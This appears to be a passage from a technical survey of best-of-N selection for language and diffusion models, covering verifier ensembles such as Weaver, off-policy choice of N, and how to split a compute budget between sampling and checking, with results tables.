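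Softening therefore protects a developer who has drawn too many candidates, but it doesn't improve the selector's ranking. Plain best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ would reach a similar peak with fewer samples. Softening is most useful when the reward model is poor. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also conclude this from theory and experiments in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. With a good reward model, softening can discard useful information, as Wachi and colleagues' pessimistic selector did.

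### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several flawed selectors can also improve agreement. Averaging them gives bad ones as much influence as good ones, but weighting them by accuracy normally requires many graded answers. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), estimates the weights from how often the selectors agree with one another.

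In a simplified version, half of all answers are correct, and verifier $i$ gives the right verdict with probability $a_i$ on correct and incorrect answers alike. If two verifiers make independent mistakes, the rate at which they agree satisfies

$$2\,\text{agreement}_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknowns, which can be solved without grading any answers. If A and B agree on 68% of answers, and each agrees with C on 56%, then A and B must be 80% accurate and C 60%, assuming that all three do better than chance. The best combined score then gives a verdict from A about 3.4 times the weight of one from C.

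The full method estimates separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers and discards the least reliable verifiers. It uses labels for 1% of the questions to estimate how many answers are correct.

The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. Suppose A is 80% accurate, while B and C are two copies of a verifier that is 60% accurate. B and C always agree, so the equations give an accuracy of 100% for B and C and 56% for A. Real verifiers aren't exact copies, but if several of them overrate the same kind of answer, the method will overestimate their accuracy. Combining them this way could therefore strengthen a shared bias, which is also a risk with metric ensembles.

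For the main test, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers per question, and 33 reward models and language-model judges scored them:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
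| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

On average, Weaver recovered 82% of the headroom, while majority voting recovered 16%. The grader was again an answer key, so these are gains in correct answers. The unweighted average did worse than a single answer on two of the four benchmarks, which shows how much the weights matter.

A later re-test in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) was less encouraging. It used the combined scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released to select the top-scoring answer from pools of 4 to 64. Accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Filtering answers with one call to a randomly chosen judge did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%. The re-test used 646 GPQA questions and answers from an earlier Llama model, so it doesn't directly contradict the 72.1%, but it suggests that Weaver's success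 on science questions may depend on the details of the set-up. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate weights to easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions by the share of correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't know.

### Choosing N from logged data

HedgeTune needs a grade for every answer in its calibration set, but a company usually has only a log of prompts, each with the one answer that a user saw and perhaps rated. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate from such a log what best-of-N would have achieved.

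Let $F$ be the share of the generator's answers to a prompt that the reward model would score below the logged answer. Without ties, best-of-N is $NF^{N-1}$ times as likely as a single sample to return the logged answer. For $N=16$, this weight is 7.4 for an answer at the 95th percentile and 0.0005 for a median one. To estimate $F$, the program samples more answers to the same prompt and scores them with the reward model, without anyone having to grade them.

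A weighted average of the logged grades would be correct on average but noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore start with a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the grade of best-of-N's pick, and use the logged grade $y$ of answer $a$ to correct it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu(\text{pick})\big]+N F^{N-1}\,\big(y-\hat\mu(a)\big)$$

The average over prompts is an unbiased estimate even if $\hat\mu$ is poor. The safer way to choose $N$ is to compute a lower confidence bound on each $N$'s gain over a single sample, adjusted for comparing many values of $N$, and then pick the $N$ with the highest bound, or $N=1$ if no bound is above zero. Picking the $N$ with the highest estimate is riskier because noise would often make a harmful $N$ look best.

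They tested both rules on GSM8K with 3,973 logged answers, values of $N$ up to 256 and two reward models of similar size. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on separate test questions:

| Reward model and generator | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
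| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, every $N$ above 1 lowered accuracy. Choosing the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of repetitions, compared with 14% for choosing the highest lower bound. Using the lower bound has a drawback when the reward model is good, as the last three rows show.

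The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of $N$. For Llama-3.2-3B, replacing OASST with Skywork turned a loss of 0.5 points at $N=256$ into a gain of 15.9. With OASST, none of the rules for choosing $N$ gained more than 0.33 points.

Logged data also provide little information about large pools. At $N=256$, almost all the weight falls on a few answers that scored very highly, so the 3,973 grades provide only about as much information as 25 would. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, which helps explain the remaining harmful choices. Although the method needs no new grades, testing $N=256$ takes at least 255 extra samples per logged prompt, or about a million in this experiment.

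None of the tests of these four repairs used human raters. The best evidence that a better selector helps with open-ended text is still Kovacs and colleagues' finding that people preferred translations selected by an ensemble of metrics over those from greedy decoding.

### When scoring costs more than sampling

Comparisons at equal $N$ ignore the compute used for scoring. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that running all of Weaver's verifiers took 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). They then trained a network with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score, which cut the figure to 1.01 exaFLOPs and kept about 98% of the accuracy. They also say that the small network adds 0.57% to the compute used for generation. These figures are consistent if both totals include generation, in which case the original verifiers used about 34 times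 as much compute as generating the 100 answers.

Leaving out the compute used for scoring can change which method looks best. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Guided searches score half-finished images along the way and use the remaining steps on the promising ones, while best-of-N finishes every image and scores it once. Researchers usually compare these methods by the number of denoising steps, which ignores the scoring.

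Counted that way, breadth-first search, a guided method, scored slightly higher than best-of-N at large budgets in Rawal and colleagues' tests with Wan2.1 1.3B. When they gave both methods the same time on the same hardware, best-of-N did better. It averaged 0.65 on a benchmark of complex prompts across budgets of up to 300 seconds, compared with 0.50 for breadth-first search. Best-of-N also beat all three guided searches in each of the nine combinations of generator and benchmark. A faster verifier would narrow the gap, so the result depends on the networks used.

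Flash-BoN reduces the compute needed to generate candidates by skipping or approximating some of the network's computations. It selects the best of these rough drafts and finishes only that one at full quality. On Wan2.1 1.3B, it took 90 seconds to reach the score that best-of-N reached in 300 seconds.

A stronger selector can give worse results under a time limit. Rawal and colleagues tried vision-language models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters as the selector for Flash-BoN. The 7B model gave the best results. The 3B model was too poor at judging images, and the 72B model was so slow that it left time for far fewer candidates.

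They gained more by changing how they used the 7B model. When it rated images from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place. They therefore used the ratings only to discard half the images, then compared neighbours in the ranking to halve the pool again, and finally compared every remaining pair. For 64 images, this takes 64 ratings and 168 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons.

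### Dividing compute between samples and checks

Iyengar asks how a developer should divide a fixed budget between drawing candidates and checking them. One experiment used eight language-model judges and assigned each check to one of them at random. A candidate passed if most of its checks were positive, and the program returned a random candidate from those that passed. Each check used as much of the budget as drawing one candidate.

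More checks help only if they raise the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.03 for correct answers and 1.05 for wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, the factors were 1.07 for correct answers and 0.75 for wrong ones, and nine checks raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. But with 64 candidates, checking each one nine times brings the total compute to 640 units, compared with 128 for checking each once.

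Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot to make the choice. It estimates how the difficulty of the questions and the judges' errors vary, predicts the accuracy of each way of dividing the budget, and chooses the best. The table gives the shortfall from the best division in hindsight, in percentage points, averaged over budgets of 16 to 1,024 units:

| Division of the budget | MATH-500 | GPQA |
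|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One check per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine checks per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Nine checks made selection more accurate but did badly on GPQA, because at a budget of 16 units they left room for only one candidate. Strict checking also does badly when there are few attempts. With a single attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, rejecting patches that a verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter check with four or more.

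A pilot's results can become outdated when the generator changes. On the HumanEval coding problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chat model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

### More samples or a better selector

The correlation formula allows a rough comparison. Suppose that drawing a candidate costs 1 unit. A cheap selector has a within-pool correlation of 0.3 with true quality and costs almost nothing to run. A better one has a correlation of 0.5 but costs 3 units per candidate, so each candidate costs 4 units in all. The table gives the expected gain in standard deviations of true quality:

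| Budget | Cheap selector | Better selector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 (4 candidates) | 0 (1 candidate) |
| 16 | 0.53 (16 candidates) | 0.51 (4 candidates) |
| 64 | 0.70 (64 candidates) | 0.88 (16 candidates) |
| 256 | 0.85 (256 candidates) | 1.17 (64 candidates) |

Below 16 units, the developer should buy samples. Above that, the better selector wins by a growing margin.

Using both selectors increases the gain further. With 64 units, the developer could draw 40 candidates, keep the 8 that the low-compute selector scores highest, and use the better selector to choose among those. If the selectors' mistakes are independent, the gain is about 1.08, compared with 0.88 for the better selector alone. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6 because the selectors share some mistakes, the gain is still about 1.0.

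These figures assume jointly normal scores, so they are least reliable for very large pools. The developer also has to know the two correlations. Grading four candidates for each of 100 prompts would estimate each correlation to within about 0.1, enough to tell 0.3 from 0.5.
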